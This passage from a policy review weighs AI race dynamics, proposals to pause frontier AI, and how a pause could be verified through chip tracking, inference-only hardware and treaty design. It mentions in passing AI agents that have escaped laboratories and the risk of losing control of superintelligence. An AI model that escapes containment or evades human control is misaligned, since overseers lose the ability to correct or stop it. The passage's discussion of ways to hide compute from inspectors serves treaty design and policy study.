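With winner-takes-all stakes and low uncertainty, both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if it expects the other to pause too. Above 8.9 times, both pause without needing that assurance. Roussel and colleagues call these three cases Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony.

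A large lead can make agreement harder. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, again with winner-takes-all stakes and low uncertainty. If the harm from losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses but the laggard races, because racing is its best chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. A moratorium would then depend on persuading the laggard to pause, perhaps by offering it a share of the benefits, which would reduce the winner's advantage.

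These low thresholds depend on generous assumptions. If racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe rather than 15%, the figure of 1.6 would rise to 2.9. Even when both states pause in the model, one still obtains superintelligence safely. A complete halt might suit the laggard better, because the laggard would keep its present position instead of slowly losing, but it would give the frontrunner less reason to stop.

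The model does not include verification. The states choose once and at the same time, so neither can inspect the other or respond to cheating. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that self-interest may not be enough and that a lack of verification could still prevent a moratorium. The omission matters little in Safe Harmony, where neither state wants to race, but in Trust a state needs some way to know that its rival has stopped.

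The paper also claims that governments increasingly recognise the danger of losing control. Its evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, a declaration by 28 countries and new safety institutes. Most of this evidence shows concern among Western publics and experts, and little of it shows how Chinese leaders weigh the danger. Trump's answer to Amodei in September 2026 was that whoever wins AI wins, which suggests that he still gave more weight to winning than to the danger.

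### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing from the premises used to justify it. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. They argue that a race under these conditions threatens in three ways the security that each state is racing to protect.

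The race could lead to war. To give one country a decisive advantage, a superintelligence would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, so the rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack before it was finished. Secrecy is unlikely to prevent this, because data centres, energy use and researchers' movements would reveal the project. If the rival could steal the research, it might not need to attack, but the country running the project would lose its lead.

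This danger depends on superintelligence being able to defeat nuclear deterrence. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could, because a first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power would have to work without a realistic test and overcome decoys, isolated computer systems and several ways of delivering a warhead. If he is right, countries have less reason to attack or to race. Karl Mueller points out in another of the essays that leaders might still wrongly believe otherwise and act on it. Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period of uncertainty before AGI, which a faster and more open race could shorten. But racing powers have strong reasons to hide what they can do, so the race may become faster without becoming more open.

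The race also makes losing control more dangerous, because an AI that can defeat the world's strongest armies could also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman add that the race makes losing control more likely, because a state would gain a decisive advantage only if AI improved too quickly for rivals to keep up. Researchers would then have little time to develop new methods of control. The first claim follows directly from the assumption of military dominance. The second is plausible but less certain, because methods that work on weaker systems might continue to work. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so someone who thinks control is easy can accept much of their reasoning and still favour a race.

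Even winning the race could destroy liberal democracy. Whoever controlled a superintelligence stronger than any foreign army would also be stronger than their own country's courts, legislature and armed forces. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, asks how Congress could oversee an agency with such power. This is a strong objection to racing in the name of democracy, but it is less likely to change a government's decision, because leaders may prefer to hold that power themselves rather than see a rival hold it, and the Chinese government is not trying to preserve a liberal democracy.

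Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. This supports their claim that even very imperfect verification could be enough, but the threshold is low because they assume that racing alone is worth far less than mutual restraint.

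The assumptions alone also do not establish that the game is a stag hunt. A decisive military advantage increases both the dangers and the prize. In the worked example, a prize of 10 and a 5% risk still produce a prisoner's dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China builds it if the United States does not. A state that regards Chinese domination as no better than losing control would go ahead. The example shows why evidence about China's intentions could matter as much as evidence about AI safety.

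### What would a lead be worth?

One reply to the trap argument is that an advantage need not be decisive to be worth seeking. A small lead could still bring better cyber defences, more bargaining power or a stronger position in a war. Seeking one would also alarm a rival less than a bid for world domination, so the risk of attack would be lower. Katzke and Futerman's position is compatible with this reply, since they distinguish keeping a general technological advantage from racing to superintelligence.

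But a smaller prize justifies less risk. If winning were worth 2 rather than 10 in the worked example, racing would be the better response to a rival's pause only if p′ were below 2%. Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis, in *Counter-considerations on AI Arms Races* (2025), notes that an AI system might be able to cause a catastrophe but not to secure one country's dominance. A country racing to build such a system could take on the full risk of catastrophe for a modest gain.

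Mateusz also asks what a country would do with a lead that was not decisive. The United States did not attack Moscow in the 1950s to preserve its nuclear lead, and greater power did not bring it victory in Vietnam or Afghanistan. If the United States would not use force to stop China from catching up, its lead might be brief. These examples count against using a lead for conquest, but they are less relevant to defence, where a country might benefit from stronger AI without attacking anyone.

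Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States needs AI to defend itself, but objects to vague talk of a Chinese "lead". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. One country might have the best model while the other had more robots in its factories, and the next release might put the other country's model ahead. A lead would matter, for example, if China could break into American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them.

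Bauschard's questions bear on Amodei's view that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese projects. A six-month gap on a mathematics test is weak evidence of how long the United States could safely delay. To judge that, a government would need to know which military or economic capability China would gain during the delay, and whether the United States could counter it. Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while treating Chinese AI as an obedient weapon, though Amodei does mention the alignment risks that Chinese projects would run. Still, the more likely those projects are to lose control of their AI, the less China gains by racing, and the more reason it has to accept a joint limit.

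### Companies under one government, states under none

Rival companies can ask a government to change the payoffs for all of them. In the lower-risk example, a company that races alone gets 5, and each company gets −10 if both race. A penalty of 6 for racing would lower those payoffs to −1 and −16. Each company would then do better by pausing, whether its rival paused (0) or raced (−15), so neither would need to trust the other. No authority can impose such a penalty on the United States or China. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake, which leaves states more dependent on verification.

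Companies might sometimes restrain themselves without government intervention. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. If this risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing is stable and racing is not, and in between either can be stable. Under pacing, the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits, while a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up. Faster safety research and greater concern for future profits favour pacing.

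Pacing slows the firms' growth. Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year at full speed, and that safety advances half as fast as AI could. Slowing AI to match safety would then reduce their growth by 10 percentage points, so pacing together would be better for them than racing together only if the yearly risk of disaster were above 10%. This threshold is high because the firms in the model consider only their own profits. A government that counted the public's losses would want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

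Hidden progress makes pacing harder. A firm that can improve its AI internally for months before releasing it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A government can require companies to report on their internal models, and it can send inspectors to check. But rival states would have to agree to such access, and each would worry about revealing military secrets.

Losing also has different consequences for companies and states. A company that loses may go bankrupt, but its staff can find other jobs and its country still has the technology, whereas a state that loses may fear for its independence. The two races are still connected, because a government that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma with a foreign power will hesitate to limit its own companies, even if they would welcome a rule that bound them all.

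## Why do some want development stopped, and for how long?

Whether rivals could agree to stop is a separate matter from whether they should. People who want frontier development halted usually reason in four steps:

1. Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence reliably safe.
2. Failure could be irreversible, because people might have no way to correct or switch off an AI more capable than they are.
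3. Developers cannot reliably predict a model's dangerous abilities before they train it.
4. The stop must therefore come early, before anyone trains a model that might be dangerous.

Supporters of a halt doubt that safety methods will be ready in time. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* points out that alignment research has moved much more slowly than AI itself, that nobody has settled which values a superintelligence should follow, and that one friendly AI would not necessarily stop an unfriendly one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI does much of the research. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices. His view requires only that developers can solve the problem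 as they go.

Other critics doubt that the first failure would be the last. A reader who replied to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a post by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, finds it deeply implausible that humanity gets only one attempt, because developers will learn from systems that fall just short of superintelligence. The July 2026 break-ins fit this view, since OpenAI found the fault and no catastrophe followed. But lessons from weaker systems could mislead. *How I think developers of frontier AI systems and regulators* quotes Anthropic's warning that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists.

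People who favour testing over stopping have to reject the claim about prediction. Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that reach certain capability levels without matching safety measures. This works only if testers notice the danger in time, and a supporter of a stop can answer that a single missed ability might be enough to cause a disaster. But a stop early enough to prevent every dangerous model will also prevent many harmless ones.

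Some critics accept all this but still oppose a stop, because they expect a rival to carry on or think the delay would cause too many deaths.

### From six months to forever

The length of the stop that supporters propose depends mainly on how long they think it will take to make AI safe. The shortest proposal came from the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make systems that followed them "safe beyond a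 reasonable doubt". Work to make existing models safer and more reliable would continue.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI thought it asked for too little, because alignment might take decades. Six months does look short for the standard the signatories set, although the letter asked for at least that long.

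No laboratory paused. Six months later, Tegmark said the letter had made people feel safe expressing such concerns, but companies were "still going full steam ahead", according to MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023). Developers have since trained many models stronger than GPT-4 without a catastrophe. Preventing one has therefore not so far required a limit as early as the letter's, though this does not show where a later limit should be.

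PauseAI, a protest movement that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, wants a pause that ends when a condition is met rather than on a set date. PauseAI (2024) proposes to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It wants individual countries to start now, above all the United States, but doesn't expect any of them to hold back for long unless others do the same. Democratic control matters because even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could serve a dictator. Elmore, in *Pause World*, hopes that a treaty under a body such as the United Nations would let the public decide how much AI to build. The GPT-4 threshold has become more drastic with time, since it would now forbid training models that many companies already sell.

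The Future of Life Institute chose a narrower target for its next campaign, which began on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and "strong public buy-in". The ban would not cover ordinary AI tools or frontier models short of superintelligence.

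The signatories included Bengio and Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI; Prince Harry; the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists five Nobel laureates and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Future of Life Institute's website has since listed 134,015 signatures. Tegmark says he invited the head of every American frontier company to sign and that none did. Some of them, including Amodei and Sam Altman, had signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

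The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, sees the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. Tegmark compares it to the rule that companies must test a medicine before they sell it. An OpenAI employee who replied to Tegmark's post objected that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what counts as working on it rather than on AI in general, and feared that a prohibition would drive the work into secrecy. Tegmark answers that lawyers can settle the definitions once people agree on the aim. That is reasonable for a petition, but a regulator would need the definitions in advance, because a company training a larger model may not know whether the prohibition will cover it.

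Another reader would have signed a statement about safety alone but objected to the condition about public support, pointing out that the public once opposed seat belts and the smallpox vaccine. The statement also doesn't specify whose support would count, and a majority of Americans could hardly settle the matter for China.

A permanent ban needs a further argument, either that nobody will ever make superintelligence safe or that people should not want it even if someone does. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the laboratories have no good plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI, and that the only way he knows of to avoid handing over control, or something just as bad, is not to build it. He would welcome a better plan, so he does not rule out building it later. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside Yudkowsky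 and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not rule it out either. It warns that superintelligence would kill everyone, but seeks to prevent it "under present conditions".

| Proposal | What stops | When the stop ends |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months, spent on shared safety protocols |
| PauseAI | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | When people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
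| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Permanent ban | AI above a chosen level of capability | Never |

Several of Tegmark's readers think the difference between "never" and "not until it is safe" doesn't yet matter in practice, because both camps want the same thing now and a later generation can lift any ban. This is reasonable for the next few years, but the two camps would disagree about measures that made superintelligence permanently hard to build. A permanent ban would also give up the medical benefits that Bostrom counts.

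### What would end a pause?

If a pause agreement did not specify how the pause should end, its members would have to argue about that later, when some of them already wanted to resume. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers this problem for a cap on the compute that anyone may use to train a model. In the paper's scenario, NATO's members and China have signed, a few weaker states have not, and nobody can switch off anyone else's data centres. Members raise the cap in steps as they meet stated conditions. Such a cap alone would not halt progress, since data and algorithms would still improve.

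Members need to agree on both the limit on AI and the reason for it. Finke's list of possible aims includes keeping AI under human control, preventing engineered pandemics, stopping military AI from undermining deterrence, and avoiding mass unemployment. A government that signed mainly to protect jobs would see little reason to resume development after a breakthrough in alignment.

Finke then rates the possible conditions on accuracy, verifiability and whether they preserve sovereignty. Members meet an accurate condition only when the danger has fallen, even if companies try to game it. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether members have met it. A condition that preserves sovereignty gives a country a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes. Finke puts accuracy first and sovereignty second.

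| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limit stays | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium |
| A member withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Members set up a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences improve enough | High | Medium | Medium |

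No condition for ending a pause is both highly accurate and easy to verify. A fixed date is unmistakable, but reaching it doesn't show that development is safe. An absence of incidents is weak evidence of safety, because existing models might behave well while their successors would not, and someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause an incident. If the pause ended when countries formed a joint project, its members might balance research and safety more sensibly, but any country whose participation was essential could prolong the pause by staying out.

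Progress in safety and defences is the most accurate condition for ending a pause, and the hardest to turn into a test. Members could ask a council of experts whether the chance of catastrophe had fallen far enough, but governments may weigh the risks differently and resent leaving the decision to the council. They could ask for mathematical proof that a system meets safety requirements, but many developers consider this out of reach. Or they could require a capable model that withstands determined attempts to make it produce harmful output, though a pass might mean little. In an example from Finke, paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking one system, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

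An agreement with no exit could last long after the danger had passed because one member refused to release the others. A country that changed its mind might also cheat if it had no lawful way to leave. Finke surveyed treaties from nuclear arms control to the Paris Agreement and found none that would end once a specified goal was achieved. Most let members withdraw, which has also caused trouble. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many governments still do not accept North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

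Finke recommends limiting the agreement to five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If members could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has yet built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started one.

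The weak point is disagreement among the members. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a country that wants to race can reject every proposed condition and wait for the limit to expire. If the limit instead stayed until everyone agreed to lift it, a country that never wanted to resume could keep it in place indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence more than stagnation should prefer the second arrangement, but governments would be less willing to sign it.

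### Would progress jump when the pause ended?

Compute overhang is the gap between the compute developers could use to train a model and the compute they actually use. If factories keep making chips during a pause, the gap grows, and developers can close it at once when the pause ends.

Suppose the compute available for the largest training run doubles every six months. After a two-year pause, a developer could train its next model with 16 times as much compute as its last. It would have had the same amount by then without the pause, so the overhang alone would not make AI more powerful than it would otherwise have been. But the pause would eliminate the intermediate models, which researchers might have learned from and society might have adjusted to.

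Regulators could restore the missing steps by raising the cap gradually, as Finke proposes. If they let the cap double every six months, developers would pass through the same stages as without a pause, but reach the 16-fold level two years later. A limit on chip production would prevent the gap from opening.

But gradual release has a drawback, because the unused chips remain. After two years, anyone who broke the limit could leap ahead by a factor of 16, so cheating would be more rewarding and more dangerous than on the first day. A known end date makes this problem worse. Finke warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse would prepare for that moment, and that members might have to restrict those preparations too. The overhang objection is therefore strong against a short pause that ends all at once, but weaker against one that ends in stages if members can catch cheats.

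Developers can make up lost time through continued research as well as unused chips. In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed a pre-training run by six weeks while its other research continued. In Lifland's forecasting model, this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the actual effect would be slightly larger. A pause that covered only large training runs might therefore gain little time.

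### Would researchers waste the time?

Critics of the 2023 letter asked what safety researchers would do during a pause. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models available in 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. If safety research needs stronger models, a pause delays both the danger and the research.

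Amodei no longer thinks this applies. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He concludes that developers should slow down rather than stop, but his reasoning also removes an objection to stopping. If researchers have a year or two of useful work to do on current models, they could do it during a pause.

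The objection becomes stronger again the longer a pause lasts. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, and after a few of them researchers might have learned most of what they could from existing models. Some work could continue regardless, such as the search for mathematical guarantees or a better theory of what human values are, but nobody knows whether that would be enough.

People who think researchers can learn what they need only from near-superintelligent systems should want a later pause rather than no pause. Bostrom's plan to build quickly and then wait before launch follows this reasoning. This plan requires developers to recognise the last safe moment, and supporters of an early stop doubt that they can. Researchers would also be working on the most dangerous systems yet built, in laboratories from which agents have already escaped.

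### Amodei's case against a stop

In his second essay, from November 2026, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

Only the worry about authoritarian states has much to do with feasibility, and it is mainly an objection to a stop that those states ignore. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz therefore asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, the dispute is about how to get one; otherwise, his case depends on the benefits and on his confidence in safety. The benefits are a reason to keep a pause short, but they cannot justify a large risk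 of catastrophe unless waiting would do little to reduce that risk.

Amodei's argument therefore depends mostly on his confidence in safety, which Mowshowitz complains he doesn't explain. Amodei also doesn't say how Anthropic would discover in time that it was wrong. This is a fair criticism, because Anthropic itself has warned that the worst scenarios might look harmless until late. The critics can't prove that safe development is impossible either, so much depends on who has the burden of proof. Tegmark wants a rule, borrowed from medicine, that would require a developer to show that a system was safe before building it, and a promise to stop on finding danger would not be enough.

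Lifland would reverse Amodei's order of events. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume research, as slowly as they could without losing. The pause would use up part of the American lead, which Finke puts at about seven months, so the talks would have to make progress quickly.

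Predicting that a stop is infeasible can help make it so. Leahy and Gabe, campaigners who have discussed moratoriums with researchers, investors and politicians, say that too many of these people privately want a stop but publicly ask for less because they think a stop has no chance. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they would like a slower pace but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. Some obstacles would remain even if everyone spoke frankly. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a global pause is highly unlikely, and one reader replies that governments should start with smaller steps, such as monitoring compute and committing to build international rules.

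Supporters of a global pause also disagree about whether one company should stop first. The writer Scott Alexander supports one but opposes telling safety-minded companies to halt, and their staff to resign, regardless of what rivals do. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause will probably fail, and that the world would then need those companies and people at the frontier. Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company could stop conditionally. It would halt its frontier training runs, move the staff to alignment and product work, invite others to follow, and resume if they did not.

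This limits the loss if nobody follows, and it gives rivals in a stag hunt some evidence that the company prefers a joint pause. But Irving concedes that a conditional promise may be no easier to get than an outright one, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous signs whether its rivals had stopped.

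## Could a pause be verified and enforced?

A government that will pause AI development only if its rival does needs a way to see what the rival is doing. Verification means checking whether the members of an agreement keep to it. Enforcement means making them comply, or limiting the damage when they don't. Researchers have published three detailed designs for such an agreement since November 2025. All rely on controlling chips, but they differ on how much development may continue and what happens to existing chips.

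### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's technical governance team has drafted a treaty, with commentary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs.

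| Type of training | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| New model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are low enough that nobody could legally repeat the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

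Anyone with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Governments would find existing chips through a combination of sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections on demand. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, while engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report a chip's activity.

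The 16-chip limit leaves some room for cheating. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s running at half its theoretical speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But it would exceed the limit on further training of an existing model in about five months, and the level that requires approval in about 15 days.

The draft also bans research that advances frontier AI or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. Governments would check on these people through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. Monitored training runs could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign of illegal research.

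Countries would enter in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the stricter limits as political support grew. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. They would respond to a violator first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting the violator's project.

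### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its design, "Plan A", in *AI 2040*, a scenario that runs to 2040. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the plan.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China make their deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause each country declares its compute, and inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres. Training takes place only in audited clusters, and researchers work in the open. If either country cheated, the other would respond, in Gan's analysis, by restarting its own development, but it could do so in time only if it discovered the cheating early. It would have less warning if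 compute kept growing during the pause.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news digest, reports that Plan A would track 98.5% of chips. It also reports that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and that the plan assumes it will take ten years for untrackable computing to become feasible. If those ten years start with the deal in 2029, they end in 2039, a year before the restart.

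Plan A allows much more capable AI than MIRI's draft does, because it needs expert-level systems to help solve alignment. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes vast numbers of them doing alignment research during the pause. But a country that put the same systems to work on a secret project would advance quickly. Open research makes secret work easier to recognise, but it also means that a country that cheats starts out knowing everything its rival knows.

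### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a pause of about ten years. They told Nautilus that factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run finished models.

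When a model answers a question, the chip passes the input through the network in one direction and leaves the weights unchanged. Training begins the same way, but then the chip compares the output with the desired one and works backwards through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. It changes the weights slightly and repeats the process. The backward step takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, and the chip must keep intermediate results in memory until the backward step is done.

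A large run also splits this work among tens of thousands of chips. Each chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. A designer could therefore make a chip useless for frontier training by removing its ability to calculate the backward step, store new weights or exchange results quickly with other chips.

Limiting a chip's arithmetic would be less reliable. Generating text needs so little arithmetic that ordinary chips use only a few percent of their capacity for it, according to Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*. But reading a long prompt needs a lot of arithmetic. Nvidia now pairs its usual processors, which read the prompt, with separate chips that write the answer, according to AI Central's *Tools For The Job*. A system sold for inference can therefore still contain hardware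 that can train models.

The most secure option is to build the weights of an approved model permanently into the chip's circuits. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has done this with a small model from Meta. The company claims that its chip produces about 17,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, but it has published no independent tests. The model has 8 billion weights and fills a large chip, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips at the same density. Buyers have had little reason to want such a chip because a better model appears every few months, but a pause would remove that drawback.

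Governments would register the existing training chips, check that nobody was training on them, and phase them out as the new chips arrived. Some of the old chips might remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen.

Phasing out the old chips would also reduce the compute overhang, which worries the AI Futures Project too, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning existing chips and the supply chain, which might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They rejected this so that people could keep the benefits of current AI. Inference-only chips could provide most of those benefits without leaving the means to train a successor.

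| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors would see | Registered clusters, approved training runs and the work of known researchers | Declared chips, audited data centres and open research | Chip factories, and old chips until their removal |
| What could be hidden | Small clusters and unpublished ideas | The untracked chips and work disguised in audited centres | Old chips missing from the register |
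| Who would act on a violation | Coalition members, above all the United States and China | The other country, by restarting | The other country, by ending the pause, and countries that supply chipmakers |

### Could a country hide its chips?

A secret chip factory is the least likely way to cheat on a pause. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), today's frontier chips are too complex to make covertly, and governments could halt production altogether if tracking failed. Only three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

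*AI breakout time* contrasts this with nuclear technology, where most parts have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier. ASML builds about 60 of its most advanced machines a year. Fithian says China can build the second-best kind but is not close to making everything it needs.

Chips that owners have already bought are harder to control. Fithian points out that businesses declare such expensive equipment to the tax authorities because they would otherwise lose large deductions. But this incentive doesn't apply to a government hiding its own chips. Scher and colleagues expect each power to assume that the other is hiding some, so MIRI's draft relies on intelligence and inspections as well as paperwork.

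They also argue that the number of missing chips matters, not their share of the total. If the world had 10 million frontier AI chips and inspectors tracked 98.5% of them, for example, the other 150,000 would be enough for a run like the one that produced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Fithian thinks took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. But one owner would have to collect those chips and power them for months without anyone noticing. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, Buteau writes that Plan A relies on this, and that inspectors need not find every chip because frontier training requires enough of them in one place to be visible.

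Distributed training, which links smaller sites, weakens that assumption. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing more efficient ways to do it, and warns that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast. MIRI's draft treats networked chips at different sites as one cluster if they work together. That closes the legal loophole, but inspectors would still have to find the sites.

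Tracking new chips is therefore the stronger half of each of the three plans, and each year without it adds to the stock of untracked chips that inspectors would later have to find. *The Closing Window* stresses that nobody knows how much hardware would have to spread before control became impossible, or whether anyone would notice when it did.

### What if training needs fewer chips?

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, regulators would have to cut the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and to less than one within three years to maintain the same protection. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

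If the same trend continued during the hardwired pause, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 after four years and two after ten. Those chips would only be enough to reproduce an existing frontier model, but going beyond it would also have become much easier. The trend would probably slow during a pause, because researchers test new methods by training models. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept that the length of their pause depends partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Their estimate of a decade therefore depends on slower algorithmic progress or much better detection.

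MIRI's answer is to stop the research, which is the most complete answer but the hardest to verify, because an algorithm can exist in a notebook or in someone's head. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a cheater who does forbidden research on a secret cluster and then trains the model on a larger, monitored one. Inspectors who review training data and methods might catch this, but they would have nothing to review if the training were secret too.

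The paper also considers software that would scan prompts and outputs for signs of AI being used for forbidden research. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, scanning would give high confidence only if it covered almost every relevant cluster. Interviews would miss such research if AI systems did most of it. This is a particular problem for Plan A, under which development pauses only after AI has reached expert level.

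### What if training looks like ordinary use?

Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model's better answers. Generating the answers can take most of the computing, and it is the same process as answering customers' queries, so a company could describe part of a training run as inference.

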